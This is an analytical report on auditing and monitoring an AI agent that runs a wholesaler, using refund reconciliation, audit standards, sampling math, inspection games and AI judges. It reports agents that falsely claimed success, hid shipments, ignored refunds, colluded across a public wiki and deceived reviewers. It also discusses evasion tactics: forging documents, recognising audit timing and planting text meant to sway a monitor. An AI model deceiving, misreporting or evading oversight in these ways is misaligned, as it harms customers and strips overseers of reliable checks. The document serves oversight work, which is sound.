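The auditor should get the statement from the bank and have suppliers send copies of their invoices to an address that the agent can't access. Otherwise, an agent that handles incoming mail could delete the invoice for an order it didn't log. The auditor can also ask the largest suppliers to list everything they billed during the month. If there are too many items to match by hand, she can use a program to match most of them, or check a sample.

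Reconciliation finds only actions that leave a record outside the company. The email provider has a copy of each message sent, and the company that hosts the web shop may keep a record of price changes. But if the agent reads a complaint and deletes it from the company's database without going through the gateway, there may be no outside record until the customer complains again. The board should therefore take particular care to ensure that the agent can take actions no outsider would record only through the gateway.

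### Privacy, confidentiality and storage

A detailed log collects the company's most sensitive information in one place. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or other access credentials in 1,326 of the raw records, from 16 of the 45 sessions. People had typed some of these into their instructions, and the agent had repeated them in its messages and commands. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that attackers target logs because these can contain users' inputs and the details of tool calls. A log that contains the bank password could also let the operating agent bypass the gateway, which is supposed to be its only route to the bank.

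Soei removes such content before it writes the ledger, and a search of the ledger for credentials found no matches. But an auditor can then see only that the agent sent a letter, not what it said, so the ledger can't settle a customer's claim that the letter discouraged her from cashing her check. The company could instead keep the full letters encrypted in a separate store and put only their hashes in the log. In a dispute, the auditor would obtain the letter and confirm that its hash matches the one in the log. The recorder should add a random number to each text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who suspects that a short, predictable entry reads "customer 419, $30, declined" could hash that sentence and compare the hashes.

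Inclusion proofs also protect confidentiality. In a dispute with customer 419, the company can show her lawyer her entry and 14 codes, and the lawyer can confirm that the entry is genuine without seeing anyone else's data.

Permanent records are hard to combine with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying that key when the company has to erase the person's data. The encrypted text stays in the log, so the hashes still match, but nobody can read it. He has not built this yet. The board also has to decide how long to keep the keys, since the law may require the company to keep some records and delete others.

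Storage is the smallest of these costs. Rhodes and Kang needed about 1.1 KB for a typical task after compression. At 4,000 tasks a day, the wholesaler would accumulate about 1.6 GB a year. Keeping everything the model read, such as web pages and documents, could multiply this by 10 or 100, but even 160 GB fits on an ordinary laptop. Paying people to read the whole log or approve every request would cost far more.

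## Testing results against outside evidence

The wholesaler's board needs outside evidence to find out whether 12,000 customers have their money, because even an unaltered log contains only what the agent's programs recorded. Outside evidence comes from a source the operating agent does not control, such as a bank or a customer. Financial auditors have long experience of gathering it, because they also have to test the claims of managers who know the business better than they do.

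### Four questions about the refunds

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, divides a set of accounts into the separate claims behind it, for instance that recorded transactions really occurred and that the accounts leave nothing out. The PCAOB wrote the standard for financial statements, not for board resolutions, but four of its questions carry over to order 48:

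| Question | Applied to the refund | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Did it occur? | Did the bank pay each refund on the agent's list? | The agent lists a refund that the bank returned |
| Is anything missing? | Did every customer who paid the fee get a refund? | The agent never tried to pay 400 customers |
| Is the amount right? | Did each customer receive $30 in money? | The agent deducted a $5 "handling cost" |
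| Is the period right? | Did each payment settle between 1 and 31 December? | The agent counts a refund for returned goods that a customer received in November |

An agent can pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth, so the auditor has to design a check for each.

### Which list to start from

Suppose the agent's list shows 11,600 refunds, all of them real, but leaves out 400 customers. An auditor who checks 300 refunds from the list against the bank's record will find 300 genuine payments. Checking all 11,600 wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the missing customers aren't on the list. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, tells auditors who are looking for omissions to select from a source that includes the omitted items. The auditor should therefore start from the customers and look for a refund to each.

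That test would miss it if the agent also sent $30 to 200 people who were never customers, because none of them would be among the customers she picked. To find false entries, she also has to start from an entry in the agent's list or the bank's record and check that the recipient is a customer who paid the fee.

The list of customers must also come from somewhere other than the agent. Order 48 has a signed list of 12,000 customers attached, but if the operating agent compiled it before the vote, the signatures prove only that the directors approved the list the agent gave them. The auditor can ask the card processor who paid the company while the fee was in force, pick payers at random, and get copies of their invoices from the email provider. Suppose she finds 300 people this way whose invoices include the fee, and five of them aren't on the signed list. Then roughly 200 customers are probably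 missing from the list, and they wouldn't be paid even if the agent paid everyone on it.

Omissions can also hide what a company owes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. An auditor might find such an agent's purchase records consistent, but the suppliers' dispatch records would show the extra shipments.

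### Ranking the evidence

According to AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. For the refund, those principles give roughly this order:

| Evidence, strongest first | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct confirmation | The bank sends the auditor its settlement file, or a customer writes to her | The customer may misremember |
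| Physical inspection | The auditor opens the returned mail and counts undelivered checks | It shows only what is there that day |
| Third-party documents | The post office gives her its receipts for the 70 checks | A receipt proves posting, not delivery |
| Documents from the agent | The agent forwards a bank statement | The agent may have altered it |

The ranking of evidence depends on the question. Counting the boxes is a better way to check whether $20,000 of packaging is in the warehouse than any letter from the supplier, but an inspection is almost no help in verifying a card refund. AS 1105 states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so ten screenshots from the agent are no substitute for one bank record.

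A board can easily overrate a bank statement that the agent forwards, because it looks like outside evidence. The PCAOB has tightened its rule on such documents for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Its *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) explains that auditors must find out how the company received and handled outside information in electronic form. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls meant to prevent that. Forgery takes little effort with current models. When Fortune's staff tried to trick Vendo, an agent from Andon Labs, one editor had Claude produce a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead. An operating agent built on a similar model could fake a document on a bank's letterhead, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts at authenticating documents.

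When the auditor contacts customers, the PCAOB's standard on confirmations, *AS 2310*, requires her to choose whom to ask, send the requests and receive the replies herself. If a reply goes to the company first, she must ask the customer to resend it to her directly. She may not use a go-between whose safeguards the company can override. The operating agent probably runs the wholesaler's email system, so she should write from her own address and get the customers' addresses from the card processor.

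The wording of the request also affects how reliable the replies are. A letter that says "Our records show a $30 refund; do you agree?" invites customers to agree without checking. AS 2310 notes that a blank form, such as one asking what refunds the customer received in December, may produce more reliable answers, though fewer people will reply. A letter asking customers to respond only if they were not paid provides much weaker evidence, because the auditor can't tell a customer who got the money from one who threw the letter away. Some customers might also deny receiving a refund in the hope of getting a second one, so the auditor should check any denial against the bank's file.

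### How many refunds to check

If a share p of the refunds failed, a random check has a chance 1 − p of landing on a good one. The chance that n checks all land on good ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident of meeting at least one failure, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so she needs 299 checks.

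| Customers without a refund | Failure rate | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25% | 11 |
| 120 | 1% | 299 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.008% | 11,400 |

The formula assumes a population so large that checking one item hardly changes what remains. In a population of 12,000, it slightly overstates the number of checks needed when the failure rate is small. If there are 12 failures, about 2,650 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The last row needs a different calculation. If one customer has no refund, a sample of n customers finds that customer with probability n/12,000, which reaches 95% when n is 11,400.

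A board can detect a large failure with only a few checks. An agent that stopped at 9,000 refunds would very probably fail one of the first 11. Finding a rare failure takes much more work. At ten minutes each, even 300 checks take 50 hours.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 customers and finds that every one received $30. If 1% or more of the refunds had failed, a random sample of 300 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. The board can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 120 customers are without their money. The 95% describes how often the method works, and a board with other reasons for suspicion should be less sure than that. The board also can't conclude that all the refunds are complete. If 49 customers were still waiting, as in the agent's report of 4 January, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 29% of the time.

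One failure in 300 raises the best single estimate to 40 unpaid customers (12,000 ÷ 300) and the 95% upper limit to about 1.6%, or 190 customers. Under AS 2315, the auditor should also consider the cause, since fraud calls for a wider inquiry than an error does. A single refund that the agent deliberately misrecorded may be more worrying than five mistyped account numbers.

These calculations hold only if every customer could have been selected and the auditor got an answer about each customer selected. If 120 of the 300 reply and all of them were paid, she can report only 120 clean results. Even if the customers who replied were typical, those results only rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%. They may not be typical, because customers who closed their accounts in anger may be less likely to reply. She has to use the bank's file to check whether the other 180 were paid.

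A larger sample also won't fix a bad test. If the auditor checks that the bank sent each payment instead of checking that it settled, she could examine all 12,000 and miss every returned refund. Professional auditors also get sampling wrong. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, refers to repeated findings about sampling in inspections of smaller audit firms.

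### When to check everything

The auditor doesn't need to sample the payments themselves, because a program can compare the bank's file with the customer list in seconds. AS 1105 gives effective automation as one reason to test every item. She can save the sample for work that a program can't do, such as asking customers whether the accompanying letter made them think they had to place an order to keep the money. Very small businesses can sometimes examine everything by hand. Andon Labs' vending machines were few enough in 2025 that staff could monitor almost every customer interaction, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

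When amounts differ, sorting by value makes sense. Suppose the wholesaler made 4,000 supplier payments last year, worth $6 million, and the 60 largest accounted for $3.9 million. The auditor can examine those 60 in full, which covers 65% of the money with 1.5% of the payments, and then sample the rest. A random sample of 60 from all the payments would probably include at most one of the large ones.

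All the refunds are $30, so the auditor should sort them by risk rather than by amount. The 400 customers whose cards failed are far more likely to be unpaid than the other 11,600. She could check all 400 and sample 299 of the rest. But she can't apply her findings from the 400 to the other customers, because she chose the 400 for their higher risk.

### An agent that adapts to the checks

The sampling formula assumes that failures don't depend on where the auditor will look. That is reasonable for failures caused by expired cards, but an agent that wants to hold back money could be careful with the work it expects her to check. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, originally for arms control, in models called inspection games.

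The simplest version has four quantities. The agent gains g if it breaks an order and nobody finds out, and loses L if the auditor catches it. The auditor inspects a given piece of work with probability p, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d. If the agent complies, it gains and loses nothing. If it breaks the order, the auditor catches it with probability pd, so its expected payoff is

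(1 − pd)g − pdL

The agent does better by complying when this is negative, which means when

p > g / (d(g + L))

With g = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.8, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%. A board that passes 40 resolutions a year would have to inspect more than five of them at random. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms treaty. The state complies if the chance of detection exceeds its gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction.

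False accusations raise the share of work the board has to inspect, because they make compliance less attractive. If the auditor wrongly accuses a compliant agent in 10% of inspections, and the agent then loses as much as a guilty one would, the board has to inspect 14.1% of the work (1 / (8 − 0.9)).

The formula also suggests that a board could audit less often by threatening a bigger loss. Raising L from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold to 1.25%. But an auditor who decides each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble will respond to the bigger penalty by inspecting less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it, finds that a larger penalty lowers the equilibrium audit rate, while the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. Economists call this the paradox of penalties, as the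 paper notes in its review of earlier work.

The board can avoid the paradox by fixing the inspection rate in advance and sticking to it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. But if the board pays for exactly four audits a year and the fourth takes place in September, the agent knows that nobody will look until January. The board would be safer deciding each month at random whether to audit, with the same probability every time.

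The board should also tell the agent the audit rate, but keep the selection secret. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that when inspections are hidden, agents respond to the rate they believe in. An agent that expects a 5% rate may therefore cheat even if the true rate is 15%. With a 12.5% chance of an audit each month, a whole year passes without one about 20% of the time, and the agent might conclude that the audits have stopped. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm in this position, which sees only whether an audit occurs and doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to do more.

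Keeping an audit secret is hard. Avenhaus describes ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where in theory the chance of an inspection should equal the fare divided by the fine. The actual figures roughly matched, so fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus attributes this partly to regular fare dodgers who recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets. An operating agent could also learn to recognize an audit, from a new login at the bank or a request for files in the same week every quarter.

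### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, so it isn't clear what value L should take. If the agent cares about nothing the board can take away, then L = 0 and the threshold becomes 1/d, which is 125% when d = 0.8, so no amount of inspection will deter it. Audits would still be worth doing because they find unpaid customers, but the board would have to pay for enough of them to catch the failures one by one.

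Some evidence suggests that agents take penalties into account. In another Andon Labs simulation, models competed to make the most money from vending machines. Claude Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. This is close to the calculation in the inspection game when L is zero. An agent that reasons this way might pay refunds if each confirmed complaint took $300 off its score. But the simulation rewarded only money, and its channel for reporting problems to management always sent the same automatic reply, so it is weak evidence of how an agent with a signed order to pay would act.

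Behavior also varies widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in the same contest and still won. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models did, although nothing comparable to a real company's penalties had changed. Training evidently affects behavior at least as much as the threat of being caught does.

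The most practical penalty is probably to reduce the agent's authority. After a confirmed violation, the board could cut the agent's daily spending limit from $20,000 to $2,000 for three months. Having less money makes nearly any goal harder to reach, so this could matter even to an agent that doesn't fear being replaced. This argument is plausible but untested. The agent would also have to remember the rule, and no penalty helps if the agent misread the order or couldn't pay.

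### Choosing the sample after the agent has committed

Suppose 3,000 customers are unpaid on 28 December and the agent learns which 300 customers the auditor will check. About 75 of those 300 will be unpaid. The agent can pay them before the deadline for $2,250, pass the audit, and keep the other $87,750. The same sample would almost certainly have exposed the shortfall if the agent had not known who was in it.

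The order of events prevents this:

1. The deadline passes, and the agent submits its complete list of refunds.
2. The auditor keeps a copy and records its fingerprint, so the agent can't later add or change a row.
3. She draws the customers at random, using a source that nobody could have predicted, such as dice or a lottery result from the following day.
4. She gets the evidence from the bank and the customers without telling the agent whom she picked.
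5. She compares the evidence with the copy of the list.

If the agent corrects its list after step 2, the auditor should accept the correction but count the original entry as wrong. Missing evidence needs similar treatment, because otherwise an agent could improve its results by losing the records of its worst cases. AS 2315 has the auditor consider what would follow if the items she couldn't examine were wrong, and whether the reason they are missing reflects on management's integrity.

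Planted test cases also help when the auditor doesn't know the right answer, as is often the case. Before the vote, while the company still charged the fee, she could have opened 20 ordinary customer accounts, bought something with each and paid the $30. She could then have let ten of the cards expire and closed five of the accounts. In December she would check whether her money arrived. If the agent were paying only half of the customers with expired cards, the chance that it paid all ten of hers would be about 0.1%.

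The auditor's test accounts have to look like ordinary customers' accounts. The agent could easily spot twenty customers who joined in the same week, each bought one roll of tape and share a billing address, and it could treat them unusually well. Because the auditor chose difficult cases on purpose, the results show how the agent handles those cases but can't be used to estimate how many of the 12,000 refunds failed.

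*PROBE* (2026) automates a version of this. It trains a language model to pose as a user and look for situations in which an agent breaks its rules. The auditing model sees only the conversation, as a customer would, while twenty separate tests check the agent's tool calls and the state of the system. The agent stays fixed throughout, so the method has not been tested on an agent that learns to recognize the auditing model.

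A board could also use planted errors to test the auditor and estimate d. If an outsider slips 20 false entries into a copy of the records and the auditor finds 16, d is about 0.8. With so few entries, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.56, which would raise the 12.5% threshold to about 18%.

### Orders that last for years

December invoices without the banned fee don't show that the agent still follows the ban in June. AS 1105 similarly says that watching people work gives evidence only about that moment and may change how they behave. If the December audit date is available to the agent, it could stop charging the fee in November and start again in January. The auditor should therefore test invoices from the whole year and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model or its instructions.

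Lasting orders give the auditor more than one chance to catch a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. Her chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit, and 1 − (1 − 0.32)³ ≈ 0.686 over three years. The survey concludes that the detection rate within each audit matters more than how often audits take place.

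Audit frequency greatly affects how long a fault goes undetected. On these figures, the auditor needs about three audits on average to find a fault (1 ÷ 0.32), so a forbidden fee could run for about three years under annual audits and three months under monthly ones. Perfect detection in each annual audit would only shorten the wait to two and a half years. The monthly invoice test in order 48 avoids most of this delay, since a program can run it on every invoice at little cost. The auditor can then spend her time on the standing orders that need human judgment.

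### Decisions with no countable result

Suppose the wholesaler also sells electric heaters, and the board resolves to "put safety before growth". For this decision, the board has no list of 12,000 items to compare with a bank file. The agent will have an explanation for every choice it made, but under AS 1105, answers from company personnel are never sufficient evidence by themselves.

The auditor can look for occasions when safety and growth conflicted. She should find them in sources outside the agent's control, such as injury complaints, test laboratory reports and letters from the insurer. If she asked the agent for its safety decisions, she would see only the ones it chose to show her.

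Suppose she finds 40 such occasions in a year, and the agent chose the safer option in 31. In 28 of the 40, the safer option didn't reduce sales, and the agent always took it. In the other 12, it would have reduced sales, and the agent took it three times. Only those 12 cases can show which aim the agent put first, and they suggest it was growth, even though the total of 31 makes the agent look as if it followed the order.

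Even this result needs interpretation, because a company that puts safety first might still sell a heater with a one-in-a-billion fault. Two reviewers could read the 12 files without seeing what the agent chose, and write down what the order required in each. If they disagree about half of the files, the auditor can't fairly call the agent's choices violations, and the board needs to explain the order better. The auditor could also plant test cases. For example, she could have a supplier offer the agent a heater with an expired safety certificate at a 20% discount, and see whether the agent buys it.

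The board can turn part of the resolution into a rule that a program can check, for example that the company sells no heater without a current certificate. The rule shouldn't replace the resolution, because an agent could collect every certificate and still hide the complaints about burning plugs. For the rest of the resolution, the auditor can show the directors what the agent gave up for safety and what it refused to give up, and the directors have to decide whether those choices match what they meant.

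## Using AI systems to monitor the agent

The wholesaler's board learns from a January audit what happened in December. To catch a wrong payment on the day the agent makes it, someone has to check the agent's work as it happens, and there is too much for people to read. A large automated company might take a million actions a day, and checking them all at three minutes each would occupy 6,250 people. The company therefore needs monitors, which are AI systems or programs that read the operating agent's actions and flag suspect ones, so that people review only those.

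Even a single investigation can involve more text than people can read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose own reports ran to well over a thousand pages.

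### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of the million actions are wrong. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber wrong ones by almost 10,000 to one. In general, if a share r of all actions is wrong, and the monitor catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

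rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Clearing 10,089 alarms a day takes 63 people. Ten people would clear only 1,600 a day, and after one week their backlog would take them 37 days to clear. A wrong payment may then wait a month for review, even if the monitor flags it within a second.

The company can run a second check on the flagged actions alone. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. If the second check also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, the results are:

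| Checks | Wrong actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two monitors with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two monitors, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 5,050 | 1.6% |
| Two monitors with identical mistakes | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, one person can review the remaining 181 alarms in about nine hours, but nine more wrong actions go undetected. Their mistakes are more likely to be unrelated if the second check uses the bank's record instead of the same log as the first.

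The wholesaler is smaller, and its agent takes about 4,000 actions a day. At the same rates, a single monitor would raise about 40 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every three days. Reading the false alarms would take two hours a day. That workload is manageable, but a reviewer who dismisses 110 false alarms for each true one may stop reading them carefully.

### What AI judges miss

Those error rates are illustrative. The measured rates for false successes, or untrue claims that a task is complete, are much worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used two sets of recorded runs to study how often agents make such claims and how well monitors detect them.

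The larger set comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It contains 9,876 runs by eight families of models. A program judged each run by comparing the system's final state with the correct one, and 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases that claim success and phrases that admit failure. The 616 messages with only claims of success, such as "your refund has been processed", counted as false successes. The 753 with only admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person, counted as honest failures. The other 361 contained both kinds of phrase or neither and were labelled ambiguous. In a human check of 200 labels, 91.5% were confirmed.

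False successes thus made up 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model often reasoned that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The other set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to handle payments, email and shopping in simulated apps. These agents end a task by entering "success" or "fail" in a database, so their reports need no interpretation. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never entered "fail". The other two gave a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) they reported success. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

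Advani then tested AI judges, which are language models that read the record of a run and decide whether the agent completed the task. He tried five judges with five different prompts on tau2-bench. Given one false success and one real success, the best combination of judge and prompt rated the false one as more likely to be a failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Showing judges the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen, did not improve this result. On AppWorld, where the judges had to distinguish false successes from honest failures, the best judge reached 54%.

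The judges on tau2-bench gave too much weight to confident language. They were shown pairs of runs in which the agent had failed both times but had falsely claimed success in one and admitted failure in the other. In 70% to 82% of pairs, they rated the run with the admission as more likely to be a failure. A company that relied on such a judge would investigate agents that admit failure more often than agents that falsely claim success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best score, 64%, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 58% when the message was included. A company may therefore get slightly better verdicts by withholding the agent's summary from the monitor.

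Much simpler programs did better. They count the words and word pairs in a run, or the types of program call it contains, and apply a statistical formula fitted to labeled examples. On tasks absent from their training data, they picked out the false success in about 83% of pairs on tau2-bench and 95% on AppWorld. On AppWorld, one sign of a false success was that the agent read data repeatedly, changed nothing and then reported success. At 1.19 milliseconds per run, one of these programs could process a million runs in about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, while a judge that takes four seconds per run would need 46 days unless the company ran many copies at once.

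Phrases in the closing message determined the tau2-bench labels, so a detector that counts words might have learned only the labeling rule. To check this, Advani trained a detector on everything except the closing message. In a less demanding test, the score fell only from 93.4% to 92.4%. The AppWorld labels don't depend on wording.

Another of the study's comparisons is less convincing. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught only 13% at the same flag rate, and Advani concludes that the detector finds four to eight times as many. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught at most 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of those runs. The detector still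 has the better scores for pairs of runs, which don't depend on how common false successes are.

A company would need to adapt such a detector with examples from its own work. A detector trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored 66% to 70%. Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's score to 79% to 83%. The wholesaler's auditor could supply examples by comparing the agent's claims with outside evidence, but if 1% of the claims were false, she would have to check about 10,000 to find 100 false ones. Advani also did not test the detector on an agent trained to avoid the patterns it detects.

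In telecom, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail domains. The simulated telecom customer could check the state of the system independently, while in the other two domains only the agent could change anything. Advani hypothesizes that agents claim success less often when somebody can check, but the evidence comes from only one domain and 15 cases. The wholesaler could still ask customers to confirm that they have received their $30 before the agent can close a complaint. Their confirmations would give the board evidence that doesn't come from the agent, even if the check didn't make the agent more honest.

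### Newer tests of AI judges

All five of Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier. A newer test suggests that a judge's performance depends heavily on what it sees and what it has to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with 400 scripted runs and inserted a fault into one step of some of them, so the correct verdict for every run was known. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the final reply, so its input was the same as for the clean run and it could not have detected these faults. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, and it flagged the clean runs just as often.

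Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags clean runs from the rate at which it flags faulty versions of the same runs. The difference here was zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 clean runs.

Advani also prompted the judges to go through each run turn by turn, but this didn't help them. Mohammadi's scripted runs with one inserted fault are probably easier to judge than the varied failures of real agents. A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs could also still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean about 36,000 false alarms in a million actions.

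*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines mistakes by AI judges of agents that operate phones. The judges included GPT-5-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some accepted a task when the agent had completed only part of it or had ignored a condition such as "cheapest" or a date. Others rejected completed tasks because the result, such as a deleted database entry, wasn't visible on the screen. At the wholesaler, a judge could similarly accept 9,000 refunds when 12,000 were required, overlook the deadline, or raise an alarm about a payment that had settled at the bank. GPT-5-mini and the Qwen model are small by the standards of late 2026, so larger judges may do better.

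### A supervisor with the same blind spots

In Project Vend, Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that supervised the shopkeeping agent Claudius, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Anthropic introduced it partly to stop Claudius from giving away too much. Discounts then fell by about 80%. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the entire sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour Cash, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

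One such blind spot appeared when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a legal problem, and Seymour Cash called the idea "brilliant", until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic didn't run the same shop with a supervisor built on another model, so the experiment can't show how much the shared model mattered. Both agents were trained to be helpful, and similar training could have made any supervisor of that generation lenient.

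The Hugging Face investigation is a second case. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI reviewers often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as something harmless, but the AI reviewer's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the researchers asked another AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

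Here too, nobody compared reviewers built on different models, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. AI reviewers in general may accept claims too readily. Either way, the repeated review didn't provide an independent check.

The benefit of independence can be calculated. If two monitors each miss 10% of wrong actions and their misses have a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss the same action is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9. That is 1% if the misses are unrelated, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if the monitors always miss the same actions. A board can make a monitor more independent in three ways:

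| What differs from the agent | Errors this can expose | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Misreadings peculiar to one model | Misreadings common to models trained on much the same text |
| The information | False entries and false claims in the agent's own records | Acts that leave no outside record |
| The paymaster, meaning whoever pays for the monitor | Problems that someone would prefer not to find | Honest mistakes |

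Access to different information probably matters most when checking the refund. Two unrelated models could both accept the false entry "customer 419, $30, settled" if they read the same records, while a simple program would reject it at once by comparing it with the bank's file. For judgments about wording or law, such as those about the onion contract, a different model or a person is more useful than another copy of the records.

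It matters who pays a monitor's provider, because the provider may fear losing its customer. If the operating agent manages suppliers, it could replace a strict provider with a lenient one or have the provider check fewer actions. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. So independence also depends on who sets the terms. The wholesaler's board should sign the monitoring contract itself, pay from an account that the agent can't use, and let the provider report any alarm directly to every director.

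### Monitors that cooperate with the agent

A monitor is useless if it helps the agent conceal something, however capable and well informed it is. There is recent evidence that AI agents cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to a research task and techniques for getting around their restrictions. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning.

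These agents were peers working on similar tasks, and none had the job of checking another, so the cases don't show that a monitor would protect the agent it monitors. But they make it less safe to assume that it wouldn't. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected one.

A board can reduce the opportunity for the monitor and the agent to collude by giving them no way to write to each other. Some contact will remain, because the monitor still reads the agent's text. An agent could put an argument for its innocence or an instruction to ignore a payment into the reason field of a log entry. A monitor that receives only the payee, the amount and the bank's answer can't be persuaded this way, but it loses information that might explain an unusual payment. The company could run one monitor with the agent's text and another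 without it, and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

### Audit agents and signed receipts

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a design that combines monitors with a signed record. Applied to the wholesaler, it would work as follows:

1. The company writes a specification of the agent's goals, its forbidden actions and the situations that require extra checks.
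2. A separate program keeps a tamper-evident log of signed receipts, one for every tool call.
3. Several audit agents, which are small models or sets of rules, read the receipts and outputs. One applies fixed rules, another uses statistics learned from examples of good and bad behavior, and a third compares the agent's explanations with its goals.
4. The system combines their findings into a single score. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent has to explain its action, and the system signs and stores the explanation.
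5. A controller can then block a tool or pause the agent.

Using different kinds of check is sensible because a fixed rule and a language model are unlikely to fail in the same way. Combining their results in one score is riskier, because the agent could break a fixed rule and still pass. If three checks count equally and the other two find nothing wrong, the score could be 0.67 out of 1, which is above a threshold of 0.6. A payment to an unlisted account should raise an alarm whatever the score. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence, because AI reviewers readily accept an agent's reasoning.

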